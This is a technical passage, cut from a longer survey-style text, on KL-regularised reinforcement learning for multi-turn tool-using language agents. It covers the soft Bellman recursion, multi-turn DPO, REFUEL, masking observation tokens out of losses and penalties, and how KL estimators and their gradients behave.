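in which each action depends on the states so far and on none of the later ones. Ordinary conditioning would put the whole sequence $S_{1:T}$ behind the bar, as though the agent knew how every coin would land. Ziebart and colleagues prove that their distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction error among those that respect this order, and they say that averaging out the future afterwards carries no such guarantee.

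*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory into two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's transitions. An agent that maximises the total is rewarded for visiting states where the environment is unpredictable. The KL penalty doesn't reward this, because the transition terms cancel. But with either objective, if the optimisation is free to alter the transitions, the solution can depend on changes to the environment that the agent can't make. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 maximum entropy model and the 2010 maximum causal entropy model are identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

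Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reached the same fork from another direction. He treated control as a question of inference: given that a trajectory turned out well, which actions did it probably contain? The answer weights each trajectory by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. For a reward that arrives at the end, and in the notation used here, this gives an action the value

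$$Q_h(s_h, a_h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{o_h \sim P}\big[\exp(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})/\beta)\big].$$

For the unreliable tool this comes to 0.83, although a query earns 0.5 on average. One very good outcome dominates the expression even if bad outcomes are far more likely, and Levine warns that the resulting agent may take extreme risks for any non-zero chance of a high reward. The inference is valid for trajectories that went well, since most queries in them did succeed, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. Levine instead finds the closest distribution that leaves the dynamics fixed, which replaces the exponential average with an ordinary one.

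His derivation uses a uniform distribution over actions in place of the KL-regularised objective's reference policy. This doesn't affect the argument, because he shows that any other distribution over actions can be incorporated into the reward.

### Solving from the last turn backwards

Xiong and colleagues state the correct solution for a tool-using agent as their Proposition 1. Start at the last turn. The history $s_H$ is fixed and no observation follows, so this is the single-response problem, with solution $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_H \mid s_H)\exp(r/\beta)$ after rescaling. The best achievable reward minus penalty from that history is the *soft value* $V_H(s_H)$. One turn earlier, the agent has to choose $a_{H-1}$ before it sees $o_{H-1}$, so the value of that action is the average of $V_H$ over the observations that may follow. The agent then faces another single-response problem, with this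 average in place of the reward. Repeating the step back to the first turn gives

$$Q_h(s_h,a_h) = \begin{cases} r(\tau), & h = H,\\[2pt] \mathbb{E}_{o_h \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h,a_h)}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big], & h < H,\end{cases}$$

$$V_h(s_h) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_h)\,\exp(Q_h(s_h,a)/\beta),$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s_h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_h)\,\exp\!\big((Q_h(s_h,a) - V_h(s_h))/\beta\big).$$

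This is the *soft Bellman recursion*. It uses a plain average over observations and a log-sum-exp, which behaves like a softened maximum, over actions.

A short calculation confirms that each step is optimal. Rearranging the last line gives $Q_h = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + V_h$, an identity that Brown and colleagues use to read action values off a policy. Substituting it into the objective at one history, for any policy $\pi$,

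$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_h] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = V_h - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, and any other policy loses $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. The 0.045 lost in the coin-flip example is this quantity.

In a two-turn example of the recursion, the agent acts again after the tool fails. It can submit a weaker partial answer worth 0.4 or a wild guess worth 0, and the reference policy does each half the time. After a success, both policies return the answer, so the value is 1. After a failure, the value is $0.25 \ln(0.5\,e^{1.6} + 0.5) \approx 0.273$, and the best policy submits the weaker answer 83 per cent of the time. The query is then worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.273 \approx 0.636$. This is more than the guaranteed 0.5, so the best policy queries 63 per cent of the time. It queries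 more often than the reference because it has a decent response to failure, but its estimate of the tool's reliability is still 50 per cent.

### The part of the reward that log-ratios miss

The recursion also determines how much of the reward a developer can recover from the policy's own probabilities. At each turn before the last, the identity for $Q_h$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{o_h \sim P}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big] = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + V_h(s_h),$$

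and at the last turn the left-hand side is the reward $r(\tau)$. Add up all $H$ equations and collect the values by turn. The result is Xiong and colleagues' equation for the reward of a trajectory:

$$r(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}}_{A} + \underbrace{V_1(s_1)}_{B} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h \sim P}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)}_{C}.$$

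$A$ is the sum of log-ratios over the agent's actions, and $B$ depends only on the prompt. $C$ measures luck by comparing, at each turn, the value of the history the agent actually reached with the average value expected after its action. If the environment is deterministic, the two are equal, so $C$ is zero.

The two-turn example has four possible trajectories. In each row, $A$, $B$ and $C$ add up to the reward, apart from rounding.

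| Trajectory | Reward | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the partial answer at once | 0.5 | −0.077 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Query, success | 1 | 0.059 | 0.577 | 0.364 |
| Query, failure, weaker answer | 0.4 | 0.186 | 0.577 | −0.364 |
| Query, failure, wild guess | 0 | −0.214 | 0.577 | −0.364 |

The trajectory with the weaker answer has a higher log-ratio sum than the one that earned the full reward, because it contains two good decisions rather than one. It earned less because it had bad luck and the other trajectory had good luck. Someone who treated $A$ as the reward would therefore rank the two in the wrong order, even if they had the optimal policy.

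$C$ averages zero over the environment's randomness, but in a single trajectory it can be large. Xiong and colleagues bound it, with probability at least 0.9, by four times the square root of the summed variances of the next value. If every observation adds the same variance, this bound grows with the square root of the number of turns. Computing $C$ exactly requires the average value over all possible observations, which can't be calculated for a web search or a human reply.

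### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong and colleagues derived the equation in order to adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other, without fitting a separate reward model. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that someone prefers $\tau^w$ to $\tau^l$ is $\sigma(r(\tau^w) - r(\tau^l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the difference of two rewards, $B$ cancels because the prompt is the same. If $C$ is zero as well, only log-ratios remain, and the training loss for a pair is

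$$-\log \sigma\bigg(\beta \sum_{h} \log\frac{\pi(a_h^w \mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^w \mid s_h^w)} - \beta \sum_{h} \log\frac{\pi(a_h^l \mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^l \mid s_h^l)}\bigg).$$

They call this loss M-DPO. Substituting trajectory probabilities into ordinary DPO and cancelling the environment's factors gives the same formula, but doesn't show that it depends on determinism. *SDPO* (2025) comments that an earlier method, Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization, extended DPO to whole sessions in this form without a rigorous proof. The derivation through the recursion supplies a proof and shows that M-DPO is valid only when $C = 0$. The same condition applies to M-KTO, their variant for trajectories labelled good or bad individually instead of in pairs.

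When observations are random, the loss favours actions that win more comparisons, which may not be those with the higher expected reward. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Their expected rewards are equal, so with a 50/50 reference and $\beta = 1$, the best policy stays at 50/50. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the risky action wins only $0.1\,\sigma(9) + 0.9\,\sigma(-1) \approx 34$ per cent of comparisons with the safe one, and M-DPO trains the policy to choose it 34 per cent of the time. Trajectory reweighting errs in the opposite direction and would choose it more than 99 per cent of the time. M-DPO gives the right answer for the fair coin against a sure 0.5, but only because the wins and losses balance.

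In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested M-DPO on their Python-writing mathematics agents, where the condition holds almost exactly. They sampled 30 attempts per problem, with up to six turns each, and paired an attempt that reached the right answer with one that didn't. They did this for three rounds, updating the reference after each. After supervised fine-tuning with the same tool, Google's Gemma-1.1-it-7B scored 77.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 46.1 per cent on the harder MATH set. M-DPO raised these scores to 83.9 and 51.2 per cent. Three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gained between 2.2 and 4.8 points on the two tests.

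A moderate KL penalty worked best. The model reached 83.9 per cent on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 81.7 at 0.01 and 82.8 at 0.5. The weakest penalty gave the largest gain in the first round, but Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model's outputs then became too uniform to provide useful pairs for later rounds. Given more than 16 attempts per problem, the models before and after training solved about the same number of problems, so training seems to have made existing solutions more probable without adding new ones.

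These gains show that the loss is useful with a code interpreter, but they don't test what happens when $C$ is large. They also test the derivation only loosely. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct attempt should win 73 per cent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, but an answer checker selects it every time. With labels like these, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratio sums widens, so it has no finite optimum. In practice, Xiong and colleagues trained for at most one pass over the data and chose a checkpoint using held-out problems.

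*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) applies a similar loss, a multi-turn DPO, to a wider range of agents and computes the log-ratios on action tokens only. Leaving out the environment's tokens is necessary, but it does not remove $C$, which depends on the values of the histories that the observations lead to.

### Methods for random observations

For agents that talk to people, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to predict the soft values, using it to estimate $C$, and adding the estimate to the loss as a margin for each pair. They leave this for future work and acknowledge that it blurs the difference between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning.

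A method that needs no second network came from Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*. Their algorithm, REFUEL, has the current policy hold a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn. From that history $s$ it samples two different responses, $a$ and $a'$, and continues each to the end of the conversation. The policy then trains on the squared error

$$\bigg(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)}\Big] - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]\bigg)^2,$$

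where $\beta$ stands for the inverse of their $\eta$. Each reward still contains the luck of its own continuation. But the best prediction under squared error is the average of the target, so over many samples the luck averages out and leaves the difference in expected reward. In the example with the risky action, the reward difference is 9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. It averages zero, and the policy stays at 50/50. The logistic curve in M-DPO is what prevents the same thing from happening there, because it counts a win by 9 as only slightly more than a win by 3.

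Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations its training data covers, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds and a better fit. They used it to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-it against a user simulated by the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-70B-it, and the smaller model outperformed the larger one in long conversations. The REFUEL-trained model also beat models trained with DPO and another single-turn method. Those baselines had a separate disadvantage because they learned from earlier turns that a different policy had written, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of handling random replies. REFUEL solves a slightly different problem from Proposition 1, because it measures divergence from the old policy instead of a fixed reference.

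Shani, Lang and colleagues keep the fixed reference policy in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They define an action's value as the expected preference for the finished conversation minus future KL penalties, averaged over the environment's replies. They then train the policy on estimates of this value. In simulated lessons, this outperformed methods that treated each turn as a separate problem.

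PPO and GRPO need no correction for $C$ when they train on trajectories sampled from the real environment, since the sampling already averages over observations. Random observations mainly add noise to their training. *RTPO* (2026) objects that an advantage computed over a whole trajectory mixes the effect of one turn with earlier history and later random events, and that attempts at the same prompt may be in very different situations by a given turn. It describes the influence of the earlier history as a bias. That is true for any single trajectory, but the influence doesn't depend on which action the policy takes at that turn, so it averages out of the expected gradient. The objection still matters in practice because a developer can run only a limited number of attempts, which leaves the averaging incomplete.

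Another approach changes how much each turn counts. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) trains agents to use a computer terminal with a loss called DMPO, which gives turn $t$ of $T$ the weight $\gamma^{t-1}(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})/(1-\gamma^{T})$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. For three turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. *SDPO* disputes the derivation of this loss, arguing that it applies the discount twice. Either way, weights that depend only on a turn's position cannot supply $C$, because two agents that take the same actions but have different luck afterwards get the same score.

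*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* finds in its derivation that the value terms no longer cancel under random transitions, and proposes a quantity called progress advantage instead of trying to recover the exact reward. Working turn by turn has a sound basis because, for the optimal policy, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $Q_h - V_h$ at every turn, however random the environment is. This difference measures how much better the chosen action was than the value of the history, before the environment's random response. The equality holds only at the optimum, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* cautions that the log-ratios of a partly trained policy need not satisfy the Bellman equations.

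Comparing two actions from the same history, as REFUEL does, requires an environment that the developer can restart from that point. With a simulated user, the developer only has to feed the transcript back in. If the agent has already changed a file or sent an email, the software also has to save and restore the environment's state, and it can't do this with a live user.

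## Leaving observation tokens out of the loss and the penalty

The formulas so far contain log-ratios for action tokens only. Training software receives an episode as one long row of tokens, and the *observation mask* marks which of them count. It is a vector $m$ with $m_t = 1$ where the policy sampled token $t$ and $m_t = 0$ where the environment supplied it. For any per-token quantity $\ell_t$, such as a clipped policy-gradient term or a log-ratio, the masked average is

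$$\frac{\sum_t m_t\, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

The mask removes observation tokens from the loss but leaves them in the context. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 31B to write database queries with tools that run a draft query or inspect a column. They multiply a padding mask by a tool-output mask and compute the loss only where the product is 1. Later turns can still attend to the rows that the database returned, and the model can learn to use those rows without being trained to generate them. An action's probability depends on the model's internal representation of the preceding text, so a gradient step on the action also changes that representation.

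Deleting observations from the context during training is different from masking them out of the loss. In Zhang (2025), *AGENT-AS-TOOL*, one model plans while a second runs web searches and reports back, and the training code overwrites each report with a padding token whose embedding is close to zero. The probabilities of the planner's next words are then computed without the evidence the planner had when it wrote them. A KL term computed this way compares the policy with the reference model on histories the policy never faced. Training on 180 questions raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, but the experiments don't compare this method with an ordinary mask.

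### Where the mask has to act

| Place | Correct treatment | Effect of leaving observations in |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient loss | Sum over action tokens | Training makes tool output more or less probable according to the episode's reward |
| Ratio to the old policy | Use action-token probabilities only | A ratio for a whole turn or episode includes text that the old policy never sampled |
| KL term | Add log-ratios on action tokens | The total no longer estimates a divergence |
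| Averaging denominator | Count action tokens | The weight of each term depends on the length of the tool output |
| Advantage estimation | Keep observation log-ratios out of the reward, and treat an observation as one step | Earlier actions get credit or blame for text the environment wrote |
| Logged KL | Apply the same mask as in the loss | The curve can move because the tool output changed |

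Including observation tokens in the ratio to the old policy is riskiest when an algorithm clips one ratio for a whole turn or episode. Suppose the policy's log-probability for a 500-token observation has risen by 0.002 nats per token since the policy generated the batch. Even if the probabilities of the policy's own tokens haven't changed, the observation raises the ratio to $e \approx 2.7$, far outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

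Because PPO usually includes the KL log-ratios in the reward, a log-ratio on a retrieved passage affects the return of every action before it. If the log-ratios on the passage add up to 50 nats and $\beta$ is 0.001, the penalty lowers the return of the query that fetched the passage by 0.05. Masking the passage in the loss doesn't fix this, because the error is in the advantage of the query tokens, which belong in the loss.

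PPO's usual estimator can also give later outcomes less weight with every token. Jin and colleagues prevent this by setting both of its decay parameters to 1. With a combined decay of 0.99 per token, a 500-token passage would reduce the direct contribution of everything after it to 0.7 per cent. A search query would then get almost no direct credit for the answer it made possible. Treating the passage as a single step avoids this. GRPO also avoids it, because it gives all the action tokens in a trajectory the same advantage.

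### Log-ratios on text the environment wrote

Log-ratios on observation tokens do not estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, because an estimate needs samples from $\pi$ and these tokens come from $P$. Let $c$ be everything before an observation token $o$. Adding and subtracting $\log P(o \mid c)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(o \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid c)}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi).$$

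This measures how much better the policy predicts the environment than the reference does. It is positive if the policy predicts better and negative if it predicts worse.

Suppose a test program prints "passed" 90 per cent of the time and "failed" otherwise, and the reference gives each word a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives "passed" a probability of 0.8 has a mean log-ratio of $0.9 \ln 1.6 + 0.1 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.331$ nats, while one that gives it 0.2 has a mean of −0.778 nats. The correct contribution to the trajectory KL is zero in both cases, since the test program produces the word. An unmasked penalty would lower the first policy's reward even though it predicts the output better than the reference does, and raise the second's even though it predicts the output worse.

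On action tokens, the expected log-ratio is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, but on observation tokens it has no lower limit. As the policy's probability for "passed" approaches zero, the mean log-ratio goes to minus infinity. If the loss includes this term directly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the model worse at predicting tool output. GRPO's usual KL estimator is never negative on any token, so there would be no negative average in the logs to warn of the problem, but averaging the estimator over text from $P$ still doesn't give the policy's KL divergence.

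### The denominator

Suppose an episode contains 500 action tokens and 1,500 observation tokens, and the log-ratios on the action tokens add up to 5 nats. The average is $5/500 = 0.01$ nats per action token. Code that sets the observation log-ratios to zero but divides by the full length of 2,000 tokens gives 0.0025 instead. If the reward term in the same loss is correctly averaged over the 500 action tokens, the penalty has only a quarter of its intended weight, so setting $\beta = 0.004$ has the same effect as setting $\beta = 0.001$ with the correct average.

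Dividing both terms by 2,000 restores their balance within the episode but makes the weight of each action token depend on the number of observation tokens. If two episodes have 500 action tokens each, but one has 500 observation tokens and the other has 3,500, each action token in the second episode counts a quarter as much as one in the first. The agent partly controls how much text its tools return, so a failed episode in which it printed a huge file would receive a weaker correction than one in which it printed a short file.

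Published formulas do not always show where the mask applies. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), Ye, Zhao and colleagues state that only tokens from the language model contribute to the policy gradient, but their printed GRPO loss sums over all positions and divides by the total length of the trajectories. This may be shorthand for a masked average. Read literally, with the mask applied only to the sum, the loss has the denominator error. The formula also does not show whether the KL term is inside the average. If it is outside and has its own correct denominator, the error weakens the reward term instead, and the effective $\beta$ in the example becomes four times too large. Jin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in the clipped term by printing the mask in both its sum and its denominator.

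Even small KL coefficients can affect training. Kakkar and colleagues compared training without a KL penalty with a schedule that used $\beta = 0.005$ for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. On a smaller Gemma 4 model, the schedule raised accuracy by 2.09 points and kept the model's outputs varied for about twice as long. They did not test a schedule at a quarter of those values, so the effect of this error remains unknown.

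### The ablation in Search-R1

Jin and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, once with the mask on retrieved tokens and once without. They tested both models on seven question-answering datasets, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. The mean score was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the model trained with the mask did better on all seven.

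The 3-billion-parameter model had a mean of 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without it. The unmasked model scored slightly higher on two datasets, MuSiQue (0.053 against 0.049) and Bamboogle (0.104 against 0.088), although Jin and colleagues describe masking as consistently better. They give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Switching the masked 7B model from PPO to GRPO lowered its mean to 0.350, about as much as removing the mask did. Masking probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

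The ablation also doesn't separate the uses of the mask. The appendix compares runs with and without "retrieved token loss masking" but doesn't specify whether the unmasked runs also included retrieved tokens in the KL penalty or the denominator. Jin and colleagues mention masking the KL term when they describe GRPO, but the ablation used PPO. The difference of 0.088 therefore can't be attributed to the KL mask. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the policy-gradient term is the more likely cause, although a large enough total log-ratio on retrieved text could still have affected the reward. Further runs that switched off one mask at a time would isolate the effect of each.

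Without masking, the policy-gradient term could do harm. After a successful episode, it makes the model more likely to write the retrieved Wikipedia passages itself. After a failed one, it makes the model less likely to write such passages, even though they may have been accurate and the mistake may have come later. *VerlTool* (2025) describes observation tokens as off-policy, meaning that they come from a source other than the model being trained, and gives the resulting instability as the reason for masking them.

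### Copied evidence and invented documents

The loss in *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excludes retrieved passages but includes any text the agent copies from them as evidence, because the policy sampled the copy and chose what to include. The agent searches, reads the retrieved documents and writes out the evidence it considers relevant before answering. The agent is told to preserve the original wording, so the evidence may be an exact copy of a retrieved passage. Part of the reward depends on how well a separate frozen model answers the question from the copied evidence. Masking the copy would stop that reward from directly training the policy's selection of evidence.

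*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) finds the text to mask by looking for the markers around retrieved documents. This fails if the model writes the markers itself and invents a document between them, because the mask would then cover text that the model generated. The paper discourages this with a format rule that forbids the model to generate documents without a search, and in the second stage of training a format violation lowers the reward by 2 points. Recording the source of each token as the software adds it to the episode would also label an invented document correctly.

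Song and colleagues state that the mask keeps external tokens out of a loss that involves the reward, the KL divergence and the advantages. In their two main settings, they set the KL coefficient to 0.0001 for Llama-3.1-8B and to zero for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the KL term had no effect for Qwen.

Kakkar and colleagues have another reason to mask. Their tools return database contents, and training on that text would reward the model for memorising particular rows. Memorised rows would be of little use in testing, because the test databases differ from the training databases, and the trained model could later disclose those rows.

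### Token boundaries

A correct mask also has to line up with the tokens the model sampled. Agent software typically works with messages. It extracts a tool call from the model's text, runs the tool, adds the result and sends the conversation back. Fireworks, which offers model training as a service, warns in its documentation that converting these messages back into tokens may not reproduce the original tokens. For example, the software may format a tool call's arguments or represent an empty message differently.

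If the model wrote a word as two tokens and the software later encodes it as one, the trainer computes the probability of a token that the policy never sampled. If the mask was stored separately, its labels are also off by one position after that word. The log-ratio to the reference policy may look normal, because both models evaluate the same wrong token. Comparing the trainer's probabilities with those recorded during sampling is more likely to reveal the error.

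Fireworks records the exact prompt tokens, sampled tokens and log-probabilities at every call to the model. If the next prompt doesn't continue the previous record exactly, the software closes that training segment and starts another from the prompt the model received. It masks the new prompt as context and keeps the sampled action in the loss. All segments from an episode share its reward and advantage. *AutoCompact* splits trajectories in much the same way after a compaction.

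A mask that marks the right tokens can still be applied one position off. A language model's output at position $t$ gives the probability of token $t+1$, so the mask must be aligned with the predicted token. If it is aligned with the input token instead, each turn loses its first action token and gains the first token of the observation. The lost token can be important, such as the first word of a decision to search or answer.

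Chat templates, which insert markers to show where each message begins and ends, make the boundary between action and observation tokens harder to identify. *VerlTool* lets each tool define stop tokens that end the model's turn. One of the stop tokens for its code interpreter is the marker that opens the output block. The model samples this marker, so it is an action token even though it looks like the start of the observation. In *Search-R1*, software writes the markers around a retrieved passage, so those are observation tokens.

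Messages that the software inserts may not fit a mask's definition. Jin and colleagues define their mask as 1 for tokens the language model generated and 0 for retrieved tokens, which doesn't cover the "Let me rethink" sentence that their software inserts after an invalid action. That sentence is an observation, so it should get a 0. Code that masks only the text between the retrieval markers would give it a 1, and if the agent then recovered and answered correctly, training would make the model more likely to write the sentence itself.

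### Training on observations as a separate task

The mask discards information that some researchers want to use. When Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Qwen3-8B to use a computer terminal, often fewer than 15 per cent of its attempts succeeded. The failures gave GRPO little to learn from, even though the terminal had returned real error messages and file listings each time. ECHO keeps the GRPO loss on action tokens and adds a second loss for predicting the terminal's output:

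$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \log \pi(o_t \mid \text{everything before it}).$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observation positions, $\mathcal{O}'$ is the subset used for prediction, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second loss. Both losses use the same pass through the model, but each has its own mask and denominator.

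| Starting model | 100 held-out tasks, GRPO → ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO → ECHO | Successes in 445 TerminalBench attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% → 63.7% | 2.70% → 5.17% | 12 → 23 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised training on about 15,000 expert demonstrations | 63.5% → 73.1% | 7.64% → 7.87% | 34 → 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% → 65.0% | 5.17% → 10.79% | 23 → 48 |

ECHO substantially improves all three models' results on the held-out tasks, which resemble the training tasks. On the public TerminalBench-2.0 benchmark, it roughly doubles a low success rate for two of the models and adds one success for the third, which had learned from demonstrations.

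These results are compatible with the ablation in *Search-R1*, because the two methods train on observations in different ways. Without a mask, PPO multiplies each observation token's term by an advantage, so a failed episode can train the model to assign lower probability to accurate tool output. ECHO trains the model to predict the output whether or not the episode succeeded. The tool output also differs, since a terminal's response depends closely on the command, while much of a Wikipedia passage depends little on how the agent phrased its query.

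The prediction loss is also separate from the KL penalty. Its average over observations is the entropy of $P$, which the model cannot change, plus $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi)$. It therefore trains the model to match the environment and doesn't involve the reference policy. An unmasked log-ratio penalty contains $\log \pi(o_t)$ with the opposite sign, so it would work against the prediction loss on the same tokens.

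Prediction training therefore makes it more important to mask observation tokens out of the KL term. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well their models predicted terminal output in episodes generated by a larger model. For Qwen3-14B on the held-out tasks, the average loss per observation token fell from 0.24 to 0.07 with ECHO, while GRPO alone barely changed it. If the reference were the starting checkpoint, this improvement would add about 0.17 nats per observation token to an unmasked log-ratio, or 340 nats over 2,000 tokens. At $\beta = 0.001$, the resulting penalty would cancel about a third of the reward for a correct answer. A masked penalty would include only the changes in what the agent writes.

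Those changes can be harmful if the prediction loss is too strong. Shrivastava and colleagues found that $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.05 worked best. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into behaviour that produced predictable but useless terminal output. A KL penalty on action tokens might limit this collapse, but their standard recipe has none, so the main results don't show how the penalty and the prediction loss interact. The team also excluded the software's fixed warnings from the prediction targets because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps.

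Random tool output is harder to use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, point out that observations often contain product names, identifiers and other strings that no model could predict. The usual prediction loss pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so it pushes hardest on the least predictable tokens. They replace it with a loss whose strength is $p(1-p)$, which reduces the push on a token with $p = 0.01$ from 0.99 to about 0.01. They also drop tokens that the model already predicts confidently and lower the weight of the prediction loss as the agent's reward improves.

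With GRPO and Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method raised the success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The 7B model gained 3 and 4 percentage points respectively. On search-based question answering, GRPO with the 3B model improved only from 43.9 to 44.8 per cent.

Other work questions whether agents should be trained to predict the exact observation. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that an observation reflects what the environment happened to reveal, and instead trains agents on descriptions of the dynamics that matter for the next decision. This beat ordinary observation prediction by up to 6.3 percentage points in one environment and 6.2 in another. *Model What Matters* (2026) keeps observations as targets but uses the agent's later responses to help select which parts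 to predict. Its prediction loss and weight are again separate from those of the reinforcement learning. Selecting what to predict would be especially important for a database agent, because predicting every returned row would encourage the memorisation that Kakkar and colleagues use their mask to prevent.

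## Computing the penalty's gradient across turns

With observation tokens masked out, the penalty consists of log-ratios on action tokens, and the optimiser needs its gradient. Developers can't compute the trajectory KL exactly, because it averages over every text the policy could write and every observation that could follow, so they estimate it from sampled trajectories. They have to choose a formula for the estimate and whether to put it in the reward or in the loss. Several common combinations of formula and placement don't give the gradient of the KL divergence.

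### Reward or loss, and three estimates

A reward-side penalty, the usual choice in PPO for language models, subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each action token. The software treats the log-ratio as a constant, like the score for a correct answer, and the policy gradient adjusts each token's probability according to the rewards and penalties from that token on. A loss-side penalty, as in standard GRPO, adds an estimate of the divergence at each action token to the loss, and automatic differentiation computes the estimate's gradient with respect to the parameters.

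John Schulman described three estimates of the KL divergence in a blog post, and later papers call them k1, k2 and k3. The log-ratio of a sampled action is $d = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$. The table applies the estimates to the first decision in the earlier search example, where the policy searches with probability 0.6, the reference searches with probability 0.2, and the divergence is 0.382 nats.

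| Estimate | Formula | If the policy searches | If it answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (k1) | $d$ | 1.099 | −0.693 | 0.382 |
| Squared (k2) | $d^2/2$ | 0.603 | 0.240 | 0.458 |
| Variance-reduced (k3) | $e^{-d} - 1 + d$ | 0.432 | 0.307 | 0.382 |

The plain estimate is correct on average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it is very noisy and can be negative. The variance-reduced estimate, which GRPO uses, adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$, which averages zero under the policy and cancels much of the noise. In the example, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.06. The squared estimate is wrong on average, though the error is small when the two policies are close.

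### What differentiating an estimate gives

An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. A change to the parameters affects the divergence in two ways. It changes the value of the estimate for each action, and it changes how often the policy takes each action. For a single decision and an estimate $\hat{K}$ with the right average,

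$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \hat{K}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat{K}\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

A loss-side penalty supplies only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step. A reward-side penalty supplies only the second.

Differentiating the plain estimate gives $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The plain estimate therefore adds noise but no penalty when it is used in the loss. It gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, because the missing first term is zero.

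Differentiating the variance-reduced estimate gives, on average,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

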